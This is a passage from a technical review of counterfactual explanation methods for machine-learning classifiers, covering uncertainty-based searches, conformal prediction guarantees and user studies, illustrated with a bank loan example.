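Adding networks improved realism, but the gain levelled off at about ten. Training the networks on adversarial examples also improved realism but made the changes less sparse. The team also found that entropy could separate real cancer records from random numbers when it was computed from 50 adversarially trained networks, but not from a single ordinary network. Because this comparison changed both the number of networks and how they were trained, it doesn't show how much each contributed. Random numbers are also probably easier to recognise than points that a search selected for low uncertainty.

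### A limit for each property

Sokol and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods often use improvised substitutes for uncertainty, such as distance to the nearest known case. They replace these with limits on the two kinds of uncertainty. Each definition asks for the highest possible target probability, subject to a condition:

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Epistemic uncertainty at the point is close to zero |
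| Connectedness | Average epistemic uncertainty in a small ball around the point is close to zero |
| Discriminativeness | Aleatoric uncertainty at the point is close to zero |
| Robustness | Average total uncertainty in the ball is close to zero |

Connectedness requires the points around the counterfactual to be plausible too. A balance of $20,000 might have low epistemic uncertainty while $21,000 has high uncertainty, which would put the applicant at the edge of the low-uncertainty region. Connectedness favours a point nearer the middle. Discriminativeness means that people can clearly tell the counterfactual from similar cases outside the target class. Robustness uses total uncertainty because new data can move a decision boundary both where examples are scarce and where classes overlap.

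For advice in several steps, Sokol and colleagues apply the connectedness condition to every step. Unlike FACE, their method doesn't require the path to pass through real people's records. They also treat unusual points as improbable instead of impossible. That could help a person with few precedents, because the members may agree about a combination of features that nobody in the data has, but the advice can then rest on their agreement instead of on evidence.

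Choosing counterfactuals by uncertainty did not work for finding close ones. A closest counterfactual has a score near 0.5, so the researchers searched for points with total uncertainty near its maximum. On breast cancer data, the results were about 35 times as far from the original input as those found by simply maximising the target probability. The model can be maximally uncertain about a point that is far from where the search began.

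### Two stages of the search

Their algorithm combines the conditions in one search. For the version that also uses distance, the steps are:

1. Start at the factual instance.
2. Sample points from a small ball around the current position, and add up their epistemic uncertainty (EU) and their aleatoric uncertainty (AU).
3. If the target probability p is below 0.5, move so as to increase log p − λ₁ · exp(EU).
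4. If p is 0.5 or more, move so as to increase log p − λ₁ · exp(EU) − λ₂ · exp(AU) − λ₂ · D, where D is the distance from the start.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until p reaches the desired level or the steps run out.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control the trade-offs. The exponentials keep log p from dominating the uncertainty terms early on, when p can be tiny and log p changes very fast.

The search lowers epistemic uncertainty from the start, so that it approaches the target class through regions where the members agree. It penalises aleatoric uncertainty only later, because aleatoric uncertainty normally rises on the way to the boundary, and an early penalty would push the applicant back towards a confident refusal. For example, if every member gives her a score of 0.3, her aleatoric uncertainty is 0.88 bits, and at 0.5 it is 1 bit.

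The other version uses no distances in its objective. It replaces D with a reward for the most ambiguous point in the ball, and this reward applies in both stages. A ball that contains an ambiguous point is probably near a boundary, so the reward is meant to stop the search from going too far.

### High confidence a long way from the data

Sokol and colleagues tested the definitions and the algorithm on nine tabular datasets, keeping only the continuous features. They used an ensemble of 20 small networks trained with DARE, a method that regularises the weights to improve uncertainty estimates.

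The definition of plausibility adds a limit on epistemic uncertainty. Compared with only maximising the target probability, this limit brought counterfactuals closer to real cases on three of the nine data sets and moved them further away on six. The two clear improvements, on the diabetes and Titanic data, came with much lower target probabilities (0.64 and 0.56), so those searches may simply have stopped earlier. The definition of connectedness did better, with improvements on six data sets, though most were small.

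The next table compares the full algorithm with DiCE, which does not use uncertainty. "Gap" is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real case. A gap of 1 means the features differ by two median absolute deviations on average.

| Data set | DiCE: target probability | DiCE: gap | Uncertainty only: target probability | Uncertainty only: gap | With distance: target probability | With distance: gap |
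|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 780 | 0.99 | 754 |
| COMPAS | 0.61 | 2.43 | 0.99 | 9.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Diabetes | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 4.54 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| FICO credit | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 3.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Home equity | 0.88 | 2.44 | 0.99 | 190 | 0.77 | 1.60 |
| Housing | 0.63 | 1.37 | 0.97 | 29.4 | 0.66 | 1.77 |

When the search ignored distance, it found points that the ensemble classified with great confidence but that were nothing like the data. A point 1,500 median absolute deviations from every known tumour measurement is not realistic.

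Adding a distance penalty solved most of this. The counterfactuals from that version were closer to real cases than DiCE's on seven of the nine data sets. But they were often barely past the decision boundary, with a probability of the target class of 0.56 on COMPAS and 0.51 on the Titanic data. This may be because the penalty takes effect once that probability reaches 0.5 and then pulls the point back towards where it started. On the breast cancer data, this version failed as badly as the version without the penalty.

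FACE always had a gap of zero, because it returns real cases. CLUE, an earlier method that uses a generative model to minimise total uncertainty, found counterfactuals on only one of the nine data sets.

The paper describes the distance version as the best for stability, meaning that similar people receive similar counterfactuals. The formula measures how much those counterfactuals differ, so a lower value is better, but the tables mark higher values as better. In the detailed results, this version had the lowest value on only two data sets. As the researchers acknowledge, the discriminativeness score is flawed because it can reward points near a boundary, which are ambiguous by definition.

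The choice of ensemble also mattered. In ordinary deep ensembles, whose members differ only through randomness in training, epistemic uncertainty was close to zero almost everywhere, so limiting it had almost no effect. On COMPAS, the average gap was 5.496 both with and without the limit.

### A guarantee for small updates

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) proposed a method with a formal guarantee for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. A counterfactual is "δ-safe" if its average predicted probability of the target class over that distribution is at least 1 − δ, and "ε-robust" if the variance of that probability is at most ε. The search penalises violations of either limit and uses a generative model to keep the counterfactual realistic and close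 to the original input.

If the network then learns from new data, the average target probability is at least

(1 − δ) − 2 · √(KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over weights is from the old one. With δ = 0.05, the counterfactual is certain to stay above 0.5 if KL is below about 0.101. The formula is more cautious than necessary. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the factor of 2 can go, which would raise the limit on KL to 0.405.

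This guarantee depends only on the old probability and how much the network changes, not on the limit on variance, so it applies equally to a confident prediction from any other search. A second theorem limits the variance after an update to at most ε + 6 · √(KL / 2). At a KL of 0.101, that allows a variance of about 1.35, but the variance of a probability can never exceed 0.25. The theorem is therefore informative only when KL is below about 0.0035.

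The bank can't know KL before it retrains, and even tiny changes add up over many weights. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, each with an independent normal distribution, and retraining shifts every mean by one hundredth of a standard deviation. KL is then 0.5, and the first formula gives a minimum probability below zero.

Duell and Fan kept the changes much smaller than that. In their example, they trained on 95% of the data, added 1% at a time, and updated only the last layer with a very low learning rate. KL stayed below 0.0005 and the target probability moved by at most 0.0024. They say the guarantee is useful only when updates are this gentle. It is therefore of little use to an applicant who spends two years saving while the bank trains a new network from scratch.

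They also compared their method with those of Schut and colleagues and with BayesCF, another Bayesian method. Their method had the lowest implausibility score on all five data sets with both kinds of Bayesian network, but it wasn't always the most valid. On breast cancer data with one kind of network, 13% of its counterfactuals failed to reach the target class, so the guarantee could not apply to them. The comparison included every counterfactual, whether or not it met the limits on δ and ε.

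### Confident extrapolation

The very large gaps in the breast cancer results are possible because a classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the data. Logistic regression is the simplest example. Its raw score is a weighted sum of the features, which an S-shaped curve converts to a probability. Moving away from the boundary in a straight line changes the raw score at a constant rate, so the probability of the predicted class gets ever closer to 1, even if no one in the data has such features.

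An ensemble of these models has the same problem. Suppose two members both place the boundary at $14,000, but their raw scores rise by 0.08 and 0.12 per $1,000.

| Balance | Member 1 | Member 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | 0.690 | 0.769 | 0.079 |
| $54,000 | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| $114,000 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 0.0003 |

The raw scores move further apart as the balance grows, but the probabilities converge. Even if no past customer had more than $50,000, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty would still be lower at $114,000 than at $24,000.

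Many neural networks behave similarly. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides the feature space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. A point that moves far enough in one direction enters a region it never leaves. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows that such networks produce arbitrarily high confidence far from their data. Radial basis function networks instead give nearly equal probabilities to all classes there.

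Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to measures of uncertainty by proving that, under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settles at a fixed level as a feature becomes more extreme. The result also covers ensembles and mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement between an ensemble's members may settle at a high level in some directions, but a search for low uncertainty will favour the directions where they agree. Since the proof concerns extreme values, limits on each feature, which Schut and colleagues allow for, would prevent the worst cases but not confident predictions in a gap between known cases.

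*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no direct comparison with the training inputs. If the members have learned nearly the same function, they disagree little even when they are all wrong.

Models of different types are less likely to make the same mistake than models of the same type, so *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) includes uncertainty about the type of model, such as a choice between a random forest and boosted trees. Sokol and colleagues discuss a linear model with an extra "background" class for regions without data, so that moving away from the data raises the probability of that class instead of the probability of approval. They would still prefer a model that handles sparse regions properly to one that needs a correction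 afterwards.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Delaney and colleagues were early to test which scores could detect counterfactuals unlike the training data. In their test with pictures of clothing, the digit network's own confidence was unreliable, but trust scores, the ratio of distances proposed by Jiang and colleagues, were significantly lower for clothing than for digits. Images that local outlier factor flagged as outliers also had a lower average trust score than the others (0.97 compared with 1.32).

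They then scored counterfactuals for digits that the network had misclassified. Those from Van Looveren and Klaise's method had an average trust score of 0.98, so they were slightly closer to another class than to their own. When parts of the network were switched off at random, the average target probability was about 0.67 for these counterfactuals and about 0.93 for the nearest real images of the target class. Counterfactuals from the method modelled on that of Wachter and colleagues had almost the same trust scores as the misclassified originals, as one would expect if the images had hardly changed.

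The real images were bound to score well, since trust scores measure distance to real images. A picture of a shirt is also much further from the digits than most bad counterfactuals would be. The researchers recommend trust scores and random switching as practical checks, but say that user studies are needed to confirm their findings.

Newer benchmarks cover more methods. In *probly*, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at distinguishing photographs of familiar kinds of object from textures and wildlife pictures. Evidential networks, which are trained to estimate their own epistemic uncertainty directly, were among the worst at this task. But a single network was hard to beat at spotting likely mistakes on familiar images. Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles have become the standard choice, though the ensembles' advantage shrinks once each member's probabilities are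 well calibrated.

These tasks may not measure what matters for counterfactuals. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods by how well they predict regret, which is how much worse a model does on an input than the best possible predictor would. Calculating regret requires the true probability of each label, which they estimated from images that many people had labelled, about 50 people per image in one data set.

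On that data set, the ranking of methods by regret was almost unrelated to their ranking by detection of unfamiliar images, with rank correlations of 0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. Repeating the regret test with new random seeds gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, so chance doesn't explain the weak relationship. The correlations were higher on photographs of faces, at 0.64 and 0.47.

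The mismatch has a theoretical explanation. The ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in two datasets, without using labels, whereas regret depends on the model's prediction and the true label. A model can therefore find a rare input easy to classify and still misclassify a common one.

This is a problem for the definitions of Sokol and colleagues, which use one estimate of epistemic uncertainty to judge both whether a counterfactual resembles the data and whether the boundary near it is settled. An estimate that works well for one purpose may work poorly for the other.

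Separating the two kinds of uncertainty may also help less than hoped. On the two data sets where Paplhám and colleagues could test this properly, combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than using the better one alone. On most of the others, inputs with high regret also had high total risk, so those data sets could not show whether separate estimates help.

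Another use of epistemic uncertainty is to reject explanations for predictions where it is high, as Zhu and colleagues propose. Their only counterfactual example is the most uncertain digit in a test set, so it is unclear how many bad explanations the rule would reject, or how many good ones.

### Low uncertainty after a search for low uncertainty

All of these tests use collected inputs, but counterfactuals are selected by a search, and the selection itself can make their uncertainty look too low. Suppose ten candidates all have a true epistemic uncertainty of 0.20 bits, and the ensemble estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. The search picks the lowest estimate, which averages 0.12 bits. The bank would report a 40% cut in uncertainty, although every candidate was equally uncertain. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied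 to uncertainty instead of distance to the boundary.

A low value of the quantity that a search minimises therefore shows that the search works, but not that the counterfactual is good. Sokol and colleagues similarly warn about methods that use the same flawed measure of distance to find counterfactuals and to evaluate them. Their own comparison mostly avoids this problem, because the version without distance was judged on scores based on distance, and its failures were obvious. But they chose the settings of FACE, CLUE and their own algorithm for the best average performance on the same six scores that they report, and don't mention doing so for DiCE, which could favour their algorithm over DiCE.

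The realism scores of Schut and colleagues are better evidence in this respect, because their search did not use the autoencoders. A bank could similarly train a second ensemble on separate data and use it only to evaluate the finished counterfactuals. In the example with ten candidates, the second ensemble's average estimate for the chosen candidate would be the correct 0.20 bits. This check would not detect an error that both ensembles share, such as growing confidence in a region where neither has any data.

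## Coverage guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can reveal errors that all of an ensemble's members share, because it compares a model's scores with real outcomes in held-out cases. It then gives each new case a set of labels instead of one, and these sets contain the true label at a rate the user chooses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this guarantee holds for any model, however badly it fits, and for any number of held-out cases. The main condition is that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

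### A threshold from nine past loans

Suppose the bank sets aside nine past loans that it did not use for training, and accepts an error rate α of 0.2. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. For each held-out loan, subtract the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome from 1. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80.
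2. Take the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out loans. This is position 8, so the threshold is 0.60.
3. For a new applicant, score each possible outcome in the same way and keep those that score at most 0.60. These are the outcomes with a probability of at least 0.4.

With a balance of $4,000, the applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 0.3, so her set contains only default. At $14,000, each outcome has a probability of 0.5, and the set contains both. At $20,000, the chance of repaying is 0.62, and the set contains only repayment.

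The n + 1 accounts for the new applicant. If she comes from the same population as the nine borrowers, the score of her true outcome is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth of the nine borrowers' scores. An error rate of 0.05 would require a tenth borrower's score. Since there are only nine, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains both outcomes.

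### Requiring a single label

Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, use these sets to restrict the search for counterfactuals. In the basic version, they solve

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ with C(x′) = {target class}

where C(x′) is the prediction set at x′. This rules out the ambiguous point at $14,000, and the applicant's target becomes a balance just above $19,000.

For neural networks, the score of a label is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability among the other labels to the label's own probability. This equals the difference between two raw outputs of the network, so the problem suits mixed-integer linear programming. Such programs combine linear conditions with yes-or-no choices, such as whether a ReLU unit is active. A solver can find the closest point that meets all the conditions or prove that none exists, but it is too slow for very large models.

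With two classes and a single threshold, the condition requires only a higher score, so the search can still end at a point away from the data, as it did in an illustration by Bilkhoo and colleagues.

Accepting more errors doesn't always bring the target closer either. In the loan example, an error rate of 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.30, so an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.7 to stay in the set. Applicants with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 get an empty set, and the target balance rises to $24,000. On Give Me Some Credit, where the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time, the average distance was 0.04 at accepted error rates of 0.05 and 0.075, but 0.09 at 0.1. The extra margin is smallest when the accepted error rate is close to the model's actual error rate.

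### A penalty on large sets

ECCCo, the earlier method by Altmeyer and colleagues, discourages large sets without forbidding them. It minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · set size

The energy is the negative of the network's raw output for the target class, so it is low for points that the model scores as typical of that class. The counterfactual is therefore plausible only to the extent that the model represents the class accurately. To make the set size change smoothly, the method gives each label a probability of being in the set and penalises the amount by which their sum exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.3.

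The energy term accounted for most of the reduction in average distance from the model's own examples. On the California housing data, removing the set-size penalty changed that distance by only 0.01 for both kinds of network. With the penalty but no energy term, the distance was almost the same as for the closest counterfactuals (4.03 and 4.04 for ordinary networks). Altmeyer and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and acknowledge that they did not study the role of conformal prediction thoroughly. Their method doesn't guarantee that the final set will contain only one label.

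### Average coverage and coverage for one applicant

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose 95% of applicants have common profiles, and their prediction sets contain the true outcome 92% of the time. The other 5% have unusual profiles, and their sets contain it only 52% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but that figure is of little use to an applicant with an unusual profile.

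Ideally the coverage rate would hold at every point. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain that for continuous features no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution without giving sets too large to be useful. No two people may have exactly the same income and balance, so we cannot tell from the data how often a set is right at one exact point. A guarantee for a neighbourhood is possible. For example, a hospital could seek 90% coverage within any five-year age range, though not for patients aged exactly 25.75.

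CONFEX therefore replaces the single threshold with local ones. One version calculates the threshold at a candidate x′ from only the held-out cases within a distance h (the bandwidth), plus the candidate itself, which is given an infinite score. At an error rate of 0.1, the threshold is then infinite if fewer than nine held-out cases are that close, and at 0.01 if fewer than 99 are. Both labels pass an infinite threshold, so the search cannot end where too few held-out cases are nearby.

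Local thresholds can also expose a model that is confidently wrong. If the bank's model predicts a 90% chance of repayment in a region where half the borrowers defaulted, half of the local scores are very high. This raises the threshold, so the prediction set includes both outcomes.

This version has a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. Hore and Barber point out that even average coverage can fail when every case gets a threshold from its own neighbourhood. They restore average coverage by centring the neighbourhood on a random point near the case, which would make the advice an applicant receives partly random.

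The version that Bilkhoo and colleagues tested most uses fixed neighbourhoods, which also makes the optimisation much faster:

1. Divide the held-out cases by some or all of their categorical features, such as type of work.
2. Within each group, split the cases at the midpoint of the feature with the widest range, and repeat until no feature's range in a part reaches h.
3. Store a threshold and a central point for each final part, called a leaf.
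4. Find the leaf for each candidate x′ and use its threshold. If x′ is more than h/2 from the central point in any feature, set the threshold to infinity.

Within each leaf, the prediction sets are guaranteed to contain the true label at at least the chosen rate. Strictly, this guarantee requires the bank to choose the leaves without looking at the held-out cases, but CONFEX uses the features of those cases to build the tree.

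### More typical, but further away

Bilkhoo and colleagues compared the methods on four data sets, using local outlier factor to judge whether each counterfactual was typical of its class. They ran Schut and colleagues' method with one network instead of an ensemble. The table shows results for neural networks with an error rate of 0.1.

| Method | Housing: distance | Housing: typical | German Credit: distance | German Credit: typical |
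|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | 0.02 | 69% | 1.69 | 75% |
| CONFEX, one threshold | 0.03 | 68% | 1.83 | 62% |
| CONFEX, tree | 0.21 | 86% | 2.58 | 100% |
| Wachter | 0.08 | 74% | 0.40 | 89% |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | 20% | 0.94 | 61% |
| Schut | 1.71 | 1% | 0.98 | 49% |

Local thresholds clearly made counterfactuals more typical, but the single threshold did not. On the housing data, local thresholds also made counterfactuals much less sensitive to small changes in the original input. But these counterfactuals required changes about ten times as large as the smallest possible ones. On German Credit, the last three methods seem to do better than the closest counterfactual, but Bilkhoo and colleagues attribute this to searches that failed to change the prediction.

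The comparison favours the tree version, because the table uses the bandwidth that gave it the highest share of typical counterfactuals. It also disadvantages ECCCo, which prioritises faithfulness to the model over plausibility. On census data, however, at most 49% of the tree version's counterfactuals for networks were typical at this error rate, compared with 62% for the method of Wachter and colleagues. On Give Me Some Credit, 97% of the closest counterfactuals were already typical, so there was little room for improvement.

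The perfect score on German Credit was obtained with few held-out cases and very small neighbourhoods, so hardly any leaf could have a finite threshold. Bilkhoo and colleagues could not measure coverage at that setting, apparently because no test applicant had a prediction set containing only the target class. The method's counterfactuals lay in regions that contained none of the test applicants.

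### Coverage after a search

Nobody knows the true label of an artificial counterfactual, so Bilkhoo and colleagues used real people as substitutes. For each test case, they found the closest other test case whose prediction set contained only the target class, and checked whether that person's true label was the target class. The table shows how often it was for neural networks, compared with an intended rate of 90%. Bandwidths are multiples of the median distance between cases.

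| Data set | One threshold | Tree, bandwidth 0.05 | Tree, bandwidth 0.1 | Tree, bandwidth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian housing | 71% | 100% | 94% | 69% |
| German Credit | 56% | no cases | 100% | 98% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 86% | 14% | 39% | 53% |
| Census income | 77% | 76% | 80% | 77% |

Coverage reached the target on two data sets when neighbourhoods were small. Small neighbourhoods made little difference on census income and made coverage far worse on Give Me Some Credit, probably in part because few people in that data set default. Many of the searches look for a counterfactual in the default class, and even among people the model confidently places there, most may have repaid. Some figures also varied widely between the two runs.

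The leaf guarantee allows such failures because it counts sets with both labels as correct. Suppose 100 new applicants fall into one leaf. Eighty get a set with both outcomes, which is always correct. The other twenty get a set with only repayment, and ten of them default. Ninety of the 100 sets are correct, which meets the 90% guarantee, but the search directs people only to points like those of the twenty, where half of the applicants default.

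Searching for a counterfactual also adds selection bias from errors in both the local thresholds and the model's scores. The guarantee for a leaf applies to people who fall into it by chance, not to applicants who saved up to reach it.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) partly addresses the selection problem by constructing prediction sets that keep their coverage for cases chosen by a data-dependent rule. This could help a bank that picks its examples from a pool of real new applicants, but the guarantee does not apply to a point that an optimiser has constructed.

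The bank could also check all the leaves at once on fresh data. For each leaf, it would look only at people whose set contains repayment alone and calculate a lower limit on the share who repay. If there are 20 leaves and each limit has at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong, the chance that any is wrong is at most 5%. The limits then hold for whichever leaf a search picks. But to establish a repayment rate of at least 90% in one leaf, the bank would need at least 57 such people, even if all of them repaid. The limit would also apply only to the leaf's average, and the closest counterfactual may lie at the edge where repayment is least likely.

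### Looking for wide intervals

Adams, Reinert and colleagues (2025), in *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*, have the opposite aim and look for counterfactuals where the person receiving the explanation, rather than the bank, is highly uncertain. In their example, someone has received several loans of £1,000 but was refused £2,000. Another case near £1,000 would teach this person little, whereas one near £2,000 with a different loan purpose or credit rating could explain the refusal.

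The method assumes that the person has seen some applications and the bank's scores for them. It trains a model on these examples to stand in for the person's knowledge, and uses conformal prediction to put an interval around its estimate of the bank's score at any point. The interval is wider where a second model expects larger errors. The bank then solves

minimise 1 / width(x′) + λ · d(x, x′)

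over all points that its own classifier puts in the other class. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9 at one point and from 0.6 to 0.7 at another equally distant one, the bank shows the first. On artificial data, the intervals were widest near the decision boundary and where the person had few examples.

In one experiment, the stand-in model had 100 examples and received one counterfactual. With a moderate λ, its predictions around the original input moved closer to the bank's in well over half of the cases. Counterfactuals chosen only for width, mainly for closeness or at random did not improve the predictions on average, so a useful example had to be both uncertain and near the original input.

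In another experiment, adding one counterfactual for each of 50 examples raised average precision, a measure of how well the model identifies the rarer class, from 0.79 to 0.88. Adding four per example gave 0.86, perhaps because they tended to come from the same uncertain region. The experiment did not test adding 50 other new examples instead, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

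The counterfactuals can be hard to interpret. On simulated card payments, one turned a chip payment of $39.63 into a fraudulent online payment of $1,635.89, and also changed the customer, the merchant, the city and the day of the week. In all these tests, a gradient-boosting model stood in for the person, and it can use such an example more easily than a human could. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that the conformal guarantee no longer holds once the counterfactual is added to the person's data, because the counterfactual is not a random draw.

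## Which counterfactuals help people understand a model

People may learn from counterfactuals differently from the model that Adams and colleagues used in their place in tests. In 2021, Kuhl and colleagues compared closest and plausible counterfactuals in an online game called the Alien Zoo, in which players had to work out what to feed a pack of imaginary animals. Players who received the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs, although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to teach players more.

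### Twelve rounds in the Alien Zoo

Each player started with 10 animals and fed them 12 times, each time choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants. A regression tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests, gave each meal a growth rate between 0 and 2, and the game multiplied the number of animals by that rate. Under the hidden rule, growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect.

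After every second round, players saw their last two meals and, for each, a meal that would have worked better. The "closest" group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the "plausible" group saw only meals from the tree's training data. The researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 26 for rushing, failing attention checks or repeatedly giving the same answers. This left 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

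The closest group pulled ahead near the end, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The researchers compared the groups in all 12 rounds but do not seem to have corrected the round 11 p-value of 0.012 for this. The usual correction multiplies it by 12, giving 0.14, so only the difference in round 12 is clearly more than chance. The groups did not differ significantly when averaged over the whole game.

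The closest group's late lead could come from a small advantage it held throughout, because growth compounds. At 30% growth per round, a pack of 10 reaches 29 after four rounds and 233 after twelve, while at 20% it reaches 21 and 89. Compounding also means that a few very good players could raise their group's average a lot.

After the game, players said which plants mattered. The plausible group judged 3.21 of the five plants correctly on average, significantly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The closest group averaged 2.85, which was not significantly better than guessing. But Kuhl and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, so the result doesn't show that plausible counterfactuals gave players a better explicit understanding. Both groups did better than guessing when asked which plants did not matter.

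The groups also gave nearly identical ratings of how helpful the feedback was (3.70 and 3.64 out of 5). In a later Alien Zoo experiment, *For Better or Worse* (2023), players who saw how they could have done better improved the most and players without explanations improved the least, but their ratings again did not differ significantly. People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor measure of what they learned from it.

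### What the game leaves out

Kuhl and colleagues suggest several reasons for the closest group's success. A counterfactual that resembles the player's own meal may seem more plausible, a near miss may motivate people to improve, and larger differences may be harder to take in. A small change may also make it easier to see which plant made the difference. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

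The researchers chose an abstract task because, as *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) explains, prior knowledge affects how people judge and use explanations. This makes the comparison fairer but removes much of the value of plausibility, because no player knows what these animals normally eat. A loan applicant, by contrast, has some idea of what people like her earn and save.

The "plausible" meals in the game were also no more typical than the others. The full data set contained every possible meal equally often, and the researchers trained the tree on a small sample of it. A meal counted as plausible if it was in that sample. Restricting the counterfactuals to plausible meals therefore made them more distant without making them more realistic.

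The game also avoided the risks that critics of closest counterfactuals worry about. The tree itself determined how the pack grew, so a meal always had the effect the tree predicted. The tree never changed, and players could make any change immediately. The result is evidence that closest counterfactuals help beginners learn a model's rule, but the experiment did not test whether people trust uncertain advice too much.

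### Counterfactuals that people draw

People already know what a 5 looks like, so images are a better test of prior knowledge. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The students saw the network's label and the correct one, and used a digital pen and eraser to help the program get the label right. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes.

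The team ran four search methods on the same images. The table shows the average probability of the correct class when parts of the network are switched off at random, and two measures of how realistic the digits are, IM1 and local outlier factor. IM1 is the ratio of reconstruction errors described earlier, and lower is better. For this version of local outlier factor, a higher value means a more typical image.

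| Source of the counterfactual | Probability, digits | Probability, doodles | IM1, digits | Local outlier factor, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest (Wachter) | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Van Looveren | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The network's predictions were far more certain for the students' images than for those from any of the methods. The students also made larger changes than every method except REVISE, even when they were trying to change as little as possible. Their images were more similar to typical examples of the correct class, based on the network's internal calculations. But they scored only very slightly better on IM1, and two methods did better on local outlier factor.

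The doodles come from a pilot study with only five students. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, the students added rotor blades, whereas the search methods changed a few pixels.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical examples to ones near a decision boundary, but this conclusion is too strong given the task they used. Students edited images of digits with a pen and eraser to correct a network's labels. They did not see how the network responded to their edits, so the safest way to correct a label was to go well past the boundary. Faint changes are also hard to make with a pen and eraser. For each digit, the team averaged all 42 students' edits into one image before comparing it with the output of a search. This averaging may have removed individual slips and made the human images look more typical.

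Nobody went on to use the edited images to learn about the network. A student who adds rotor blades shows what a helicopter should look like. A search that changes a few pixels shows what was enough to change this network's answer. These edits are useful for different purposes, just as explaining a decision is different from recommending an action.

An older experiment by Cai and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues review, did measure understanding. It asked 1,150 people to draw doodles for a program to recognise. When the program failed, seeing similar drawings from the intended class improved people's understanding of it, but seeing similar drawings from other classes did not. This supports using typical examples when people already know what the class looks like, though the experiment did not compare close and distant counterfactuals.

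### Ranges instead of single points

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test how a counterfactual's distance from the boundary affects understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest. In its experiment, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. One group saw closest counterfactuals, which described a similar house that the model would value at €50,000 less. Another saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. These are generated by searching for a whole region of valid counterfactuals, so they leave room for error that closest counterfactuals don't. A third group saw feature importance scores, and a fourth saw no explanation.

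Only people shown interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than those shown no explanation. But the estimated benefit of closest counterfactuals was three quarters as large and narrowly missed significance. The types of explanation did not differ significantly. People also saw the model's price before giving their own estimate, so the interval group may have done better by staying closer to that price. When people had to predict the model's price for a new house, none of the explanations helped.

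In the last part of Röber and colleagues' experiment, people could give their own estimate or leave it to the model. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. They did not vary the model's accuracy, so the result shows that interval counterfactuals can increase reliance on a model, but not that they help people rely on it only when it is right.

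### What people notice and what they choose

People may not notice when a counterfactual has little support. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with distance from the original input, distance from the training data or agreement between two classifiers. Of seven computed measures, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings, at 0.31.

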